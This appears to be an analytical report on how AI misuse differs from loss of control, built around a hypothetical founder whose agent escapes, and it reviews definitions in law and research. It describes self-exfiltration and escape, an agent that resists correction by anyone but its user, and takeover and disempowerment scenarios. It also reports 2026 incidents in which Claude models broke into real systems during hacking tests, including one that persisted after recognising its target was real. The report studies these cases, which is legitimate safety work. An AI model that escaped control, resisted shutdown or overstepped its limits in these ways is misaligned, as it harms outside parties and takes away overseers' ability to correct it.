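| What happens | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Hendrycks and colleagues | Slattery and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The founder orders an attack on a rival's hospital equipment and can still stop the agent | Misuse | Malicious use | Human, intentional |
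| The founder asks for market leadership, and the agent copies itself out of reach | Accident, with structural causes | Rogue AI, perhaps encouraged by a race | AI or "other"; intentional for the agent but not the founder |
| The founder orders a seizure of power, and the agent escapes and carries on | Misuse and accident | Malicious use and rogue AI | Human or "other", intentional |

"Misuse" describes what a person intended, while "loss of control" describes what people can no longer do, so the same event can be both. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that loss of control could result from someone deliberately releasing a highly agentic system. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that people might do this to cause harm, to speed up technological progress, or because they think AIs deserve rights and freedom. Someone who frees an AI out of sympathy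 intends no harm, so a deliberate release isn't always misuse.

### Why people keep them apart

The distinction is useful in practice mainly because different causes call for different remedies. On the AI Alignment Forum, a commenter called zeshen compares AI disasters to gun deaths. Better safety procedures might prevent an actor from mistaking a real gun for a prop, laws and security might prevent a school shooting, and better international relations might prevent a war. Zeshen accepts that all three have complicated causes, but thinks the categories help people decide what to do.

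To prevent malicious use of AI, Hendrycks and colleagues propose limiting access to dangerous systems, checking who the customers are and making developers legally liable. Against rogue AIs, they put more weight on technical research, such as work on whether a system honestly reports what it believes. Checking the founder's identity wouldn't reveal that the agent plans to copy itself, and an honest agent could still help a founder who wants to hurt people.

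The warning signs differ as well. Someone planning an attack may ask for suspicious things, hide records or refuse inspections. A misaligned AI may deceive its own user, who then has reason to report it. With a user-aligned AI, the founder has nothing to complain about until the escape. The agent could pass a check for malicious users, because a request to lead a market looks innocent, and a check for misalignment, because it is honest with the founder. That is a good reason to supplement both checks with others, such as whether anyone besides the founder can stop the agent.

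The distinction also determines who is to blame, at least in simple cases. If the founder orders the attack on the hospital equipment, the founder is to blame, no matter how many engineers helped build the agent. If the agent attacks the hospital against the founder's wishes, the blame falls on whoever built or deployed it carelessly. Courts already distinguish in a similar way between a driver who deliberately runs somebody over and a manufacturer that sells a car with faulty brakes.

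Another reason to distinguish these risks is that reducing one can increase another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that governments might respond to the threat of terrorists using AI by keeping powerful systems in the hands of a trusted minority, who could then use them to entrench a totalitarian regime. Similarly, aligning AI better with its users can make a takeover by AI less likely but a takeover by people more likely. Anyone who treated all of this as a single "AI risk" might not notice that reducing one part was making another worse.

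### Whose values the outcome shows

In *Misalignment and misuse*, Katja Grace (2020) argues that the categories become less helpful when applied to particular scenarios. She starts by defining misuse as cases where the people involved wanted the bad outcome, misalignment as cases where the AI wanted it and its human creators didn't, and accidents as cases where the people in power didn't want it but it happened through error.

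Grace then imagines Bob, who is deciding whether to buy an AI that devises business strategy. With it, his business will thrive instead of struggling. Bob suspects that if everyone keeps buying such systems, the systems will control everything within a few hundred years, but he buys one anyway, much as businesses use gas vehicles despite climate change. The AIs turn out to want certain businesses to succeed in name only. They eventually spend all the resources in the universe on many thriving twenty-first-century companies, which makes the future worthless.

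The outcome reflects the AIs' strange values, which suggests misalignment. But it happened only because people like Bob knowingly chose it, which suggests misuse. It might also count as an accident by the technology's makers, or by the legislators who left the decision to Bob. Grace concludes that the disaster needed both a misuser and a misaligned AI, and that this is a natural way for an economy to destroy the future.

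Bob fits Grace's own definition of a misuser only loosely, because he never wanted a worthless future but accepted it to get a good business. Ethicists have long distinguished what people intend from what they merely foresee, and the law often does too. But this objection mainly affects whether we call his choice misuse, since the choice was still necessary for the disaster.

The probability of a disaster depends heavily on whether it needs both causes or only one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the user is reckless and an independent 30% chance that the AI has strange values. If the disaster needs both, as in Bob's case, its probability is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. If either is enough, the probability is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 44%. The figures are invented, but they show that the value of each safeguard also depends on whether the disaster needs both causes.

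| | Disaster needs both causes | Either cause is enough |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 6% | 44% |
| No user is reckless | 0% | 30% |
| No AI has strange values | 0% | 20% |
| Both probabilities halved | 1.5% | 23.5% |

If a catastrophe requires both a malicious user and a misaligned AI, removing either one is enough to prevent it, and people needn't agree on whether to call it misuse or misalignment. If either one can cause a catastrophe alone, each needs its own remedy, so the distinction matters. The second case seems more realistic for very powerful AI, because a malicious user could cause a catastrophe with an obedient agent, and a misaligned agent could cause one even if its user is decent.

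Making the AI loyal to its user may not help even in Bob's case. Bob doesn't care what happens in several hundred years, so an AI that shared his priorities exactly would have no reason to care either, and might help him in ways that ruin the distant future. To remove this danger by changing the AI, its makers would have to align it with other people as well as Bob, including some who haven't been born.

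### Whether "accident" and "misuse" leave out the main danger

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, David Krueger (2023) mainly objects to treating "accident" and "misuse" as the only choices. Krueger thinks most of the existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. Krueger also objects that "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable and excuses people who should have known better, and that "misuse" suggests a villain who set out to destroy the world. Almost nobody wants that, but many people are selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit.

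The founder is a good example of the person Krueger has in mind. A founder who has heard that agents with open-ended goals sometimes copy themselves, but gives the instruction anyway because a rival is gaining ground, is reckless rather than malicious or merely unlucky. Law and insurance routinely deal with recklessness, so people can still be blamed for harm that falls between "accident" and "misuse."

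Several researchers defended the distinction in the comments. Rohin Shah thought that "accident" assigns more blame than "structural", since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, while a structural problem may be nobody's fault in particular. Steven Byrnes wanted different words for an AI killing everyone depending on whether the people who switched it on wanted that to happen. He said newcomers tend to assume that any warning about AI must be about people who want that outcome, even after he has told them many times that he means the case where they don't.

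Rob Bensinger suggested that if someone tries to use an AI to become a dictator but fails to align it, the result should be called an accident. His reasoning was that what people want to do with an AI makes no difference if they can't get it to do it, so the would-be dictator's AI would behave much like anyone else's.

If an AI serves the dictator and then escapes, the result is still misuse by Bensinger's reasoning, because the dictator succeeded in aligning the AI and it goes on to carry out the plan. If the dictator repents a week later and can't call the AI back, it is doing what the dictator once wanted but no longer wants. It would be more useful to know that the plan was malicious from the beginning and that the dictator repented too late to affect it than to argue about when misuse turned into an accident.

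Byrnes agreed with Krueger that the two words don't cover everything. He imagined two countries at war, each with an AI that its generals have told to win, and between them the AIs kill everyone. Each AI did only what its designers wanted, and neither side was necessarily a bad actor. Krueger replied that even here it would be odd to say the designers had intended the outcome, and that it is perhaps best to think of intentions as incomplete specifications. Likewise, the founder intended the agent to achieve market leadership but had no intention either way about most of what it would do to get there.

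### Ngo's misaligned coalitions

Richard Ngo goes further and proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk he describes as a provocation, he argues that the distinction made sense while AIs were tools. Once AIs are agents, a person misuses one by telling it to do something on its own. From then on, it could behave much like an AI that decided to do the same thing itself.

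Ngo supports this with technical parallels. In each case, researchers working on misalignment and researchers working on misuse face nearly the same task.

| To prevent misalignment | To prevent misuse | What the tasks have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor what the AI does | Monitor what users do with the AI | They need much of the same monitoring system |
| Detect an AI that behaves well until it changes its mind | Detect a backdoor that somebody has planted in an AI | Certain inputs make the AI change its behavior radically |
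| Stop AIs from passing one another hidden messages | Stop users from tricking an AI into breaking its rules | One party gives an AI an input that leads it to do something bad |

Ngo also compares a rogue AI to a concentration of power. He argues that the power of the group behind a threat matters more than whether a human or an AI leads it. He thinks states have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, although most people discuss them as something terrorists might build with freely available AI. The threat from terrorists is an argument for restricting access. But states will have powerful AI whether or not developers release it, so widely available AI might help everyone else defend themselves. Similarly, a misaligned AI running on a server in the Bahamas is a very different threat from one that a major military uses everywhere.

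Ngo therefore suggests speaking of "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that attempt to grab power illegitimately. Terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations would both count. Either the humans or the AIs might be in charge, or nobody might know which. He thinks it usually isn't necessary to find out.

The proposal fits the case of the founder and the agent fairly well. If the agent hacks into other companies' machines to store its copies, the victims need to detect the break-in and remove the copies, and to do that it makes little difference whether the founder ordered it. Police and engineers would also have less reason to argue about who should handle it. Existing security rules give the proposal some support. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which applies to the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, defines insider threats to include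 both disgruntled employees and a model that copies itself out of secure storage.

But it is unclear what counts as acting "illegitimately". An agent that legally buys a thousand suppliers, or wins over politicians with good arguments, may end up with as much power as one that breaks the law. So the founder and the agent might never count as a misaligned coalition, even when everyone else depends on them for food and electricity.

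Who is in charge also affects how the threat can be ended. If the founder directs the coalition and can stop the agent, arresting or persuading the founder might be enough, but it wouldn't be after the agent has escaped. A founder who commands the agent will also try to hide it from investigators, while one who has lost control of it may be their best witness, with all the messages and passwords they need to understand it. Ngo's parallels therefore hold best for detecting dangerous behavior and least well for deciding how to respond.

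Misuse and loss of control are different in this practical sense, but a single disaster can start as one and become the other. When an AI serves one person, it helps to ask separately what the person wanted and who can still stop the AI. The founder's agent might begin as a legitimate business tool, be misused when the founder grows ambitious, and then escape human control, while pursuing the founder's goal equally faithfully throughout.

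### How people could lose influence with no villain and no escape

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how humans could lose influence without a malicious user or an AI escaping control. In Chin and colleagues' summary, the economy, culture and states could each stop serving human preferences because of the incentives they face as AI gradually changes society. People would end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

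To see how this could happen with loyal AI, suppose every company in a country has an agent like the founder's, but one that hasn't escaped. Each agent does what its owner wants and stops when told to. Companies replace workers with agents because agents are cheaper, and owners soon leave most decisions to the agents because they are faster. The government comes to depend on taxes on a few companies instead of taxes on millions of workers' wages, so it has less reason to listen to the people who used to earn those wages. An owner who worries about this can switch off their own agent, but then a competitor takes their customers and little else changes.

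People could even grow richer for a while. Suppose that a country's income is 100 units and ordinary people receive 60% of it. If total income grows twentyfold while their share falls to 6%, their income doubles from 60 units to 120. If their share then falls to 1%, they have 20 units and are poorer than when they began. By then they may have little influence with which to demand more. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment, and relative disempowerment is dangerous partly because it can lead to absolute disempowerment.

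Loyal agents might also help prevent this. If the owners asked what would happen in twenty years, honest agents could warn them and perhaps help them negotiate an agreement to keep people in important jobs. That would work best if the owners wanted to keep everyone else involved. But the owners lose influence last, and some may not mind much. An agent aligned with such an owner would have no reason to press the matter.

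*Gradual Disempowerment* therefore gives a reason not to treat misuse and escape as the only dangers. It also fits a wider use of "loss of control". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a division between passive and active scenarios. In passive ones, people delegate important decisions to AI because they trust it or because competition pushes them to. In active ones, AI systems work around human oversight or oppose it, either through unintended behavior or because somebody deliberately designed them to. Active loss of control can therefore include misuse by a malicious designer.

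Chin and colleagues also discuss a 2024 paper by Bales, which separates three ways an AI takeover could disempower people. AI might dominate them by exercising power over them, incapacitate them by making them less able to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by taking the key role in deciding humanity's future. The founder's escaped agent could incapacitate every competitor without trying to dominate them. A country full of obedient agents could disenfranchise nearly everyone, including people whose lives remain comfortable.

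### What the official definitions cover

Governments and expert panels have had to define misuse and loss of control, and their definitions affect how to classify an AI that evades its developer but still obeys its user.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the state's law on the most powerful AI models, covers this case fairly directly. Its definition of catastrophic risk lists three kinds of conduct by a model: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it; and evading "the control of its frontier developer or user".

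Because the definition uses the word "or", a model meets it by evading either of them. An agent that obeys the founder but evades its developer counts, and so does one that evades the founder while its developer can still stop it. It is less clear whether the definition applies if the founder moves the model to a private data center and locks the developer out. The model would be beyond the developer's control, but arguably the founder did the evading rather than the model.

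The law also requires a risk that the model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. An escape that harms nobody wouldn't be a catastrophe under this definition. Hundreds of harmful business deals might not be one either, if other people's losses from each deal fell below the threshold and a court treated the deals as separate incidents.

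A different list determines which events a developer must report to the state, normally within 15 days. It includes "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", but the law doesn't define loss of control. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. Nobody has to be hurt, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that the catastrophic risk has materially increased. An agent that lied to its developer for the founder's sake could therefore count even if it was completely honest with the founder, while one that lied only to the founder could count only under another heading.

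SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. The requirement doesn't include the meaning of catastrophic risk or whose control a model has to evade.

The July 2025 text of the EU's code of practice defines loss of control as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It is unclear which humans this means. If it means any humans who ought to have that ability, the developer losing it is enough to count as loss of control. If it means humans in general, an agent that still obeys the founder hasn't caused a loss of control, because one human can direct it and shut it down. The first reading seems more useful for a code about what developers must do, but the second is also natural.

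The code lists misalignment with "human intent or values" as a possible source of the risk. That wording could cover an agent that follows the founder's intent perfectly but disregards everyone else's values. The code also includes "concentration of power" among the examples developers should draw on when looking for risks. But the four risks it specifically requires them to consider are weapons capable of mass harm, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. That requirement would cover a founder who used an obedient agent to dominate a country only if the takeover involved one of those four risks.

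In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting describe the code as a voluntary tool that companies can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. They recommend reviewing and updating it regularly, perhaps every two years, so the wording on loss of control could become more precise.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by international experts, uses a narrower definition. As quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), it requires that AI be "outside of anyone's control" and that people could regain control only at extreme cost, if at all. An agent that obeys its founder is under someone's control, so it doesn't meet this definition, whatever has happened to its developer. The definition is close to what "escape" means here, but a system that people could recapture at extreme cost would meet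 it and might not count as an escape.

According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the Report places loss of control among the risks from malfunctions and malicious use in a separate category. The word "malfunction" fits the founder's agent poorly, since the agent may be working exactly as the founder hoped. An engineer might reasonably answer that an agent nobody can switch off has a fault, even if its owner is happy with it.

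Other definitions differ mainly in whose control they measure. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* says control is lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes a definition from the Institute for Security and Technology in which a system departs from its authorized constraints and "the human operator" can no longer prevent unintended outcomes or restore an earlier safe state. If the founder is the operator, an agent that obeys the founder probably doesn't meet this definition. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* called loss of control "poorly defined to date" and said it covers a very wide spectrum that includes even a chatbot getting around a restriction.

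| Definition | Whose control matters | Does it cover an agent that evades its developer but obeys its user? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer's or the user's | Yes, if the risk of harm is large enough |
| EU code of practice | "Humans", without saying which | Only if the developer's loss is enough |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Anyone's | No |
| *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* | The developer's | Yes |
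| Institute for Security and Technology | The human operator's | Probably not, if the user is the operator |

A definition based on the developer's control assumes the developer should have that control, which is a problem if the developer is the one planning a coup. If only the user's control counts, a dictator with a perfectly obedient army of machines has no control problem. The Report's definition avoids choosing between them, but under it an agent's status can change without any change in its behavior. If the founder's agent obeys nobody else and the founder dies, the agent may be outside anyone's control, even though it goes on doing exactly what it did before.

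## What a user's wishes are worth once nobody can correct the AI

Once the founder's agent has escaped, only its own loyalty keeps it acting on the founder's wishes. How far that loyalty can be trusted depends partly on how the agent escaped, because some escapes are a sign that something was wrong with it.

### How a loyal AI could get out of control

A user might set an AI free on purpose. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio considered this the fastest route to a rogue AI. Someone with the skills and the means could build an AI and give it the explicit goal of destroying humanity. Such an AI would be dangerous because it would be completely loyal to its user. Anger, hatred and psychotic episodes already lead some people to violence, but such people are fairly rare and hardly any of them can kill millions. A nuclear bomb takes huge amounts of money and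 expertise to build, and it destroys only one city. Bengio feared that public instructions for building a rogue AI would let many people make something worse, though he added that AI was not yet powerful enough.

Somebody had tried this a month earlier with ChaosGPT. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* reports that the user gave the agent goals including destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality, and set it to run until it succeeded. It searched the web for the most destructive weapons, settled on a Soviet nuclear bomb from 1961, and decided to tweet about it to attract like-minded followers. It also recruited a second AI agent to do research. When the second agent replied that it was focused only on peace, ChaosGPT tried to trick it into ignoring its programming, failed, and went back to searching the web. By the time of the article,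 it had produced two tweets from an account with 19 followers. According to The Decoder, it ran on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official service, so OpenAI could have ended the experiment by closing the user's account.

An AI agent could now be much harder to switch off. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that earns enough to pay its own running costs, copies itself to new machines and adapts when circumstances change. It survives if new copies start faster than people can shut down old ones, and it can keep running even if its operator "loses interest or disappears". In April 2026, Qu and colleagues knew of no agent that could do all this, partly because small errors still built up over long jobs. In October, Sourbut (2026) wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI agents had already broken into other people's systems and out of their own, but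 that a full escape was still hypothetical, though perhaps not far off. A report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, makes a stronger claim: "If sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon" (quoted by Hermes, 2026, in *Guilty On Two Counts*).

People other than Bengio's would-be killers might also release such an agent. In Hyperdimensional's *On the loose* (2026), the policy writer Dean W. Ball reports meeting people, some quite wealthy, who say they intend to release swarms of agents that nobody owns. Some think of it as performance art, and others are convinced that mere computation can't be dangerous. Qu and colleagues add a commercial motive, because an agent that doesn't depend on any one company's platform is less likely to lose its income when that company suspends an account.

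An AI may also escape because escaping helps with its task, as the founder's agent did when it copied itself to protect the company's lead. Bengio thought that companies competing fiercely for market share might give their AI more autonomy to make it stronger, and that it could then do massive harm while pursuing an intermediate goal, even if they had told it to avoid large-scale harm. Ball likewise thinks that any capable agent with a long task may try to keep money, passwords and spare copies of itself.

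Or the user may lose the ability to direct the AI. *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026) mentions a director of AI safety at Meta whose own agent deleted her emails in bulk and ignored her repeated commands to stop. That was a small failure, but a more capable agent might ignore its user for longer and do more damage. The user might also lose the only password, or a rival might sabotage the line of communication. If the founder stops checking on the agent for a few years, the company may no longer know how to reach all its copies.

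These escapes differ in what they show about the agent's loyalty. If an agent breaks out to protect its task and the founder objects, its loyalty was already flawed, and outsiders shouldn't expect much from it. An escape caused by a lost password is no evidence about loyalty. An agent the founder released deliberately may be perfectly loyal, but someone who releases a powerful AI that nobody can recall probably doesn't give much weight to other people's safety. A user-aligned agent would give it no more weight than the founder does.

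### How the match between the AI and the person can fail

Even if the agent's goals match the founder's wishes on the day it escapes, they may not match later, and nobody can correct the agent's understanding of those wishes. This is a problem even for dynamic alignment, which sounds much safer than static alignment because the agent tries to keep up with the founder's wishes as they change. A dynamically aligned agent that reliably heard and obeyed an order to stop wouldn't have escaped, so one that has escaped can only follow the founder's wishes as it understands them.

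Suppose the founder comes to regret what the agent is doing to smaller companies. A statically aligned agent would carry on, while a dynamically aligned one would want to change course but would first have to decide whether the regret counts, since the founder might want to give everything up on Sunday night and feel differently on Monday morning. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of how people's moral preferences shift over time, suggests that the right response depends on whether the change is arbitrary or comes from adopting new values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers eight ways to decide which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve, and concludes that there may be no definitive best answer. While people can still correct the agent, the founder can settle the matter by repeating the order, but after an escape the agent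 alone decides.

The agent might also influence what the founder wishes for. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a standard based only on satisfying people's expressed preferences can't distinguish an AI that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they want. A dynamically aligned agent might therefore talk the founder out of the regret. A statically aligned one might try to prevent it, at least while the founder's cooperation was useful. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that AI assistants could do something similar across a whole society by tying their users to values that are slowly becoming obsolete.

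The founder's death doesn't change what a statically aligned agent does. A dynamically aligned one has no current wishes left to follow, so unless its makers planned for this, it has to choose between stopping, obeying an heir, following the founder's last wishes and guessing what the founder would have wanted. Stopping would be best for many outsiders, but it would give the company's rivals a reason to kill the founder. A founder who foresaw this would probably tell the agent to continue. The law has long limited people's control over others after their death. Under a traditional common-law rule, a person's conditions on who will inherit property must take effect, if at all, within 21 years of the death of somebody who was alive when the person set them. An escaped agent could keep enforcing the founder's wishes beyond any such limit, as long as it could pay for electricity.

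Impostors are a bigger problem for a dynamically aligned agent, because such an agent takes new orders. Someone who convincingly imitates the founder's voice could turn the agent against the founder's company. If the impostor can direct the agent reliably, it is under the sole control of the wrong person, so it hasn't escaped human control.

The agent can protect itself by checking who is giving the orders, but this makes it harder for the real founder to stop it. After an escape, police, rivals and governments might pretend to be the founder and order it to shut down. Suppose 99 of every 100 such orders are forgeries and the agent's check is right 95% of the time. Out of 10,000 orders, 100 are genuine and 95 of those pass the check, but so do 495 of the 9,900 forgeries. An order that passes has only about a one in six chance of being genuine, so a loyal agent has good reason to ignore it.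 A secret code would work far better than recognizing a voice, as long as the founder never lost it and nobody stole it.

Sooner or later the agent will also face questions that the founder never considered, such as what to do when the company has no rivals left. It could try to infer what the founder would want after learning all the facts. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes this approach as useful when people change their minds because they have learned something, but the approach doesn't settle what to do when their values themselves change. It can also leave the founder's protests with almost no effect. If the founder tells the agent to stop, it may conclude that a better-informed founder would have told it to continue. A statically aligned agent would base this imaginary founder on the person who gave the original instruction, and a dynamically aligned agent would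 keep revising it, but either could obey the imaginary founder over the real one.

Finally, an escaped agent may have many copies, and they may diverge. Dynamically aligned copies could receive news at different times, so that one helps the founder sell the company while another sabotages the sale. Statically aligned copies avoid this only if their goals really do stay fixed. *The alignment stability problem* argues that an AI that keeps learning after release will effectively shift in its alignment, even if it never tries to change its preferences. If each new generation of copies has a 1% chance of losing the founder's goal, a line of copies is more likely than not to have lost it after 69 generations.

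Competition could make this worse. Bengio argued that evolutionary pressure among AI systems would favor more autonomous ones, and that the most dangerous AI would be one whose main goal was to survive and reproduce. Suppose that one copy in a thousand stops serving the founder and only makes more copies of itself, so that its line grows 10% faster each month than the rest. After about six years, that line would make up half of all the copies, and the founder's original agent might have little effect even if it were still loyal.

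| What happens after the escape | Statically aligned agent | Dynamically aligned agent |
|---|---|---|
| The founder has a change of heart | Carries on as before | Changes course if it finds out and thinks the change is genuine |
| The founder dies | Carries on as before | Has no current wishes to follow, so it stops, finds an heir or guesses |
| An impostor gives orders | Ignores them | May obey them, or may ignore the real founder to be safe |
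| A new question comes up | Extends the founder's old wishes | Extends the founder's latest wishes, as it understands them |
| Copies spread | They keep the same goal unless learning or copying errors change it | They may also disagree about what the founder wants now |

### When society has lost control but one person has not

A user-aligned agent can be out of everyone else's control long before it is out of the founder's. Retraining by its developer might make it serve the founder less well, and a court-ordered shutdown could make the company lose its lead. The agent has no reason of its own to obey the developer or the court, and if the founder wants it to refuse, obeying them would be disloyal. Its loyalty therefore leads it to resist correction by anyone except the founder.

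The difference between this and an escape can depend on who controls the money. Qu and colleagues compare ways an agent's copies could handle their earnings. If all the copies draw on one account that the founder can empty, the founder can stop them by cutting off their money, but nobody can do that if each copy keeps what it earns. The copies might also keep enough to run on and send the founder a share of the rest. The founder could then get rich from copies that nobody, including the founder, could stop. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because developers have more reason to build them.

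Outsiders are usually better off if one person can still stop the agent, since they can bargain with that person or arrest them. But a founder could prepare for an arrest by telling the agent to ignore any order from a prison cell. If the agent complied and the founder had no way to take the instruction back, the arrest would leave nobody in control of the agent. Even without such an instruction, a loyal agent might reasonably doubt that an order given under threat reflected what the founder wanted.

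One person's control also tends not to last. If the founder has a 3% chance each year of dying, becoming seriously ill or losing access to the agent, the chance of at least one of these happening within twenty years is about 46%. A successor could reduce the risk, but the founder might not trust anybody enough to name one.

Control by one person isn't always less dangerous than escape, though. A founder who wants to hurt people can keep giving an obedient agent new targets, while an escaped agent might at least ignore the founder's choice of targets.

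### Degrees of loss of control

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, offers a way to compare these cases. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios involving loss of control, of which 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the cost. They consider how severe the harm is, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and how persistent it is, meaning how hard it is to interrupt. They distinguish three degrees:

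- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though still possible.
- Strict loss of control causes the greatest possible harm and is permanent, as with human extinction.

Deviation covers damage below about $1.4 billion, an American threshold for a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. None of the 12 scenarios fell below that threshold. Eight counted as Bounded and the other four, all about extinction, as Strict. Stix and colleagues therefore don't regard Deviation as true loss of control, although they think some cases may be early warnings of it.

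The table applies their categories to cases from this section and to the founder's story.

| Case | Degree |
|---|---|
| An agent deletes its user's emails and ignores her orders to stop | Deviation |
| ChaosGPT searches for weapons and posts two tweets | Deviation at most, since OpenAI could have cut it off |
| Escaped copies of the founder's agent write advertisements on a few rented machines | Unclear: little harm, but nobody can stop them |
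| The founder's agent escapes and ruins other companies until governments shut down many data centers | Bounded |
| The founder's agent does the same damage, but the founder can stop it and won't | Bounded in its effects, though one person still has control |
| The escaped agent destroys humanity to protect the company's lead | Strict |

The copies that write advertisements are hard to classify because Stix and colleagues use the same estimate of economic cost for both severity and persistence. A harmless agent that nobody can remove scores low on both, even though it is very persistent. Stix and colleagues recommend further research on cases where severity and persistence differ. They also describe a "suspended" loss of control, in which an AI may be gathering resources but hasn't yet caused a disaster. The copies might fit this category, although nobody observing them from the outside could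 be sure whether they were preparing for anything.

Another difficulty is that, if only the founder can stop the agent, how persistent the harm is depends on who is trying to stop it. The founder could interrupt it with a single command, while everyone else might need to shut down a large part of the internet.

Stix and colleagues also argue that loss of control is implausible unless an AI malfunctions, and they count misalignment as a malfunction. A deliberate release seems to be an exception. If somebody builds an AI, tells it to run free and it does exactly what they wanted, it hasn't malfunctioned from that person's point of view, but nobody can stop it. Stix and colleagues say in a footnote that misuse could cause misalignment or a malfunction, but a release can succeed without causing either. They also leave out human disempowerment as too uncertain, so their scale has no clear place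 for a world where everyone is comfortable but an escaped agent makes all the important decisions.

### An escaped AI that finishes its task and stops

Some escapes might do almost no harm. Suppose the founder tells an agent to translate the company's manuals into forty languages by Friday and then shut down. On Wednesday the data center announces repairs, so the agent moves to machines that nobody can trace. It finishes on Friday and shuts down. It had escaped, because nobody could have stopped it for two days, but the only harm was that the machines' owners lost some computing time.

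Ball's essay gives a practical reason why an agent like this might not last. Large language models are expensive to run, unlike most software, so an escaped agent has to keep finding money or computers, and an agent with nothing left to do has no reason to look for them. Ball also notes that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face's network in 2026 didn't copy themselves elsewhere or try to obtain replacement computers, which they might have done if they had been trying to survive a shutdown. The think tank's report is about agents with the opposite aim. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) summarizes the report's concern as agents that never stop, rather than agents that go rogue on a task.

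Static alignment is an advantage here because the job stays the same, though it causes most of the trouble when the founder changes their mind. Founders nearly always want something else, so a dynamically aligned agent would finish the manuals and then look for the next thing the founder wanted.

The agent and every copy of it still have to recognize when they have finished. If the agent made a thousand copies and each had an independent 99.9% chance of shutting down properly, the chance that all of them would do so would be only about 37%. The most likely result of a failure is that one or two copies would keep checking a finished manual for spelling mistakes until somebody noticed the electricity they were using.

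## What the breaches of 2026 show about AI that pursues an assigned task

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each found that their models had broken into outside organizations' computer systems while working on tasks the companies had given them. None of these models had escaped human control, since their developers could still shut them down. But the cases are some of the most direct evidence available on whether an AI that sticks to an assigned task also respects the limits intended by the people who assigned it.

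Both companies were testing how good their models were at hacking. In such a test, a model tries to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to prove that it got in. The developer usually turns off the filters that would block hacking in a released product to see what the model can do without them.

### Three Claude models on the open internet

After OpenAI disclosed its case on July 21, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models got into real organizations' systems. The instructions had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests had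 left the machines online.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** was looking for a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. In four runs it attacked the real one, and it reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. It realized in every run that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason. In two of the runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
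- **Claude Mythos 5** published harmful software on a public site, expecting its fictional target to install it. Fifteen real systems ran the software within about an hour. One belonged to a security company that Claude hadn't known existed, and Claude used what it obtained there to get further into that company's systems. Early on, it had noted that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that everything was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.
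- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It later worked out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped.

Anthropic saw no sign of a model "pursuing a goal of its own". It had asked the models to break into something without telling them where they could look for the flag, and they kept trying to do what it had asked. The companies they attacked were outsiders, and nothing in the instructions protected them.

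Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This low rate doesn't measure how often Claude attacks a real system when it has the chance, because Claude may never have had that chance in many of the runs. It would be more useful to know how often a model holds back after realizing that its target is real. Opus 4.7 didn't hold back on any of the four occasions when it could have.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organizations' systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* stresses that the cause was not a model deciding to break out. METR, which evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, initially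 for eight weeks.

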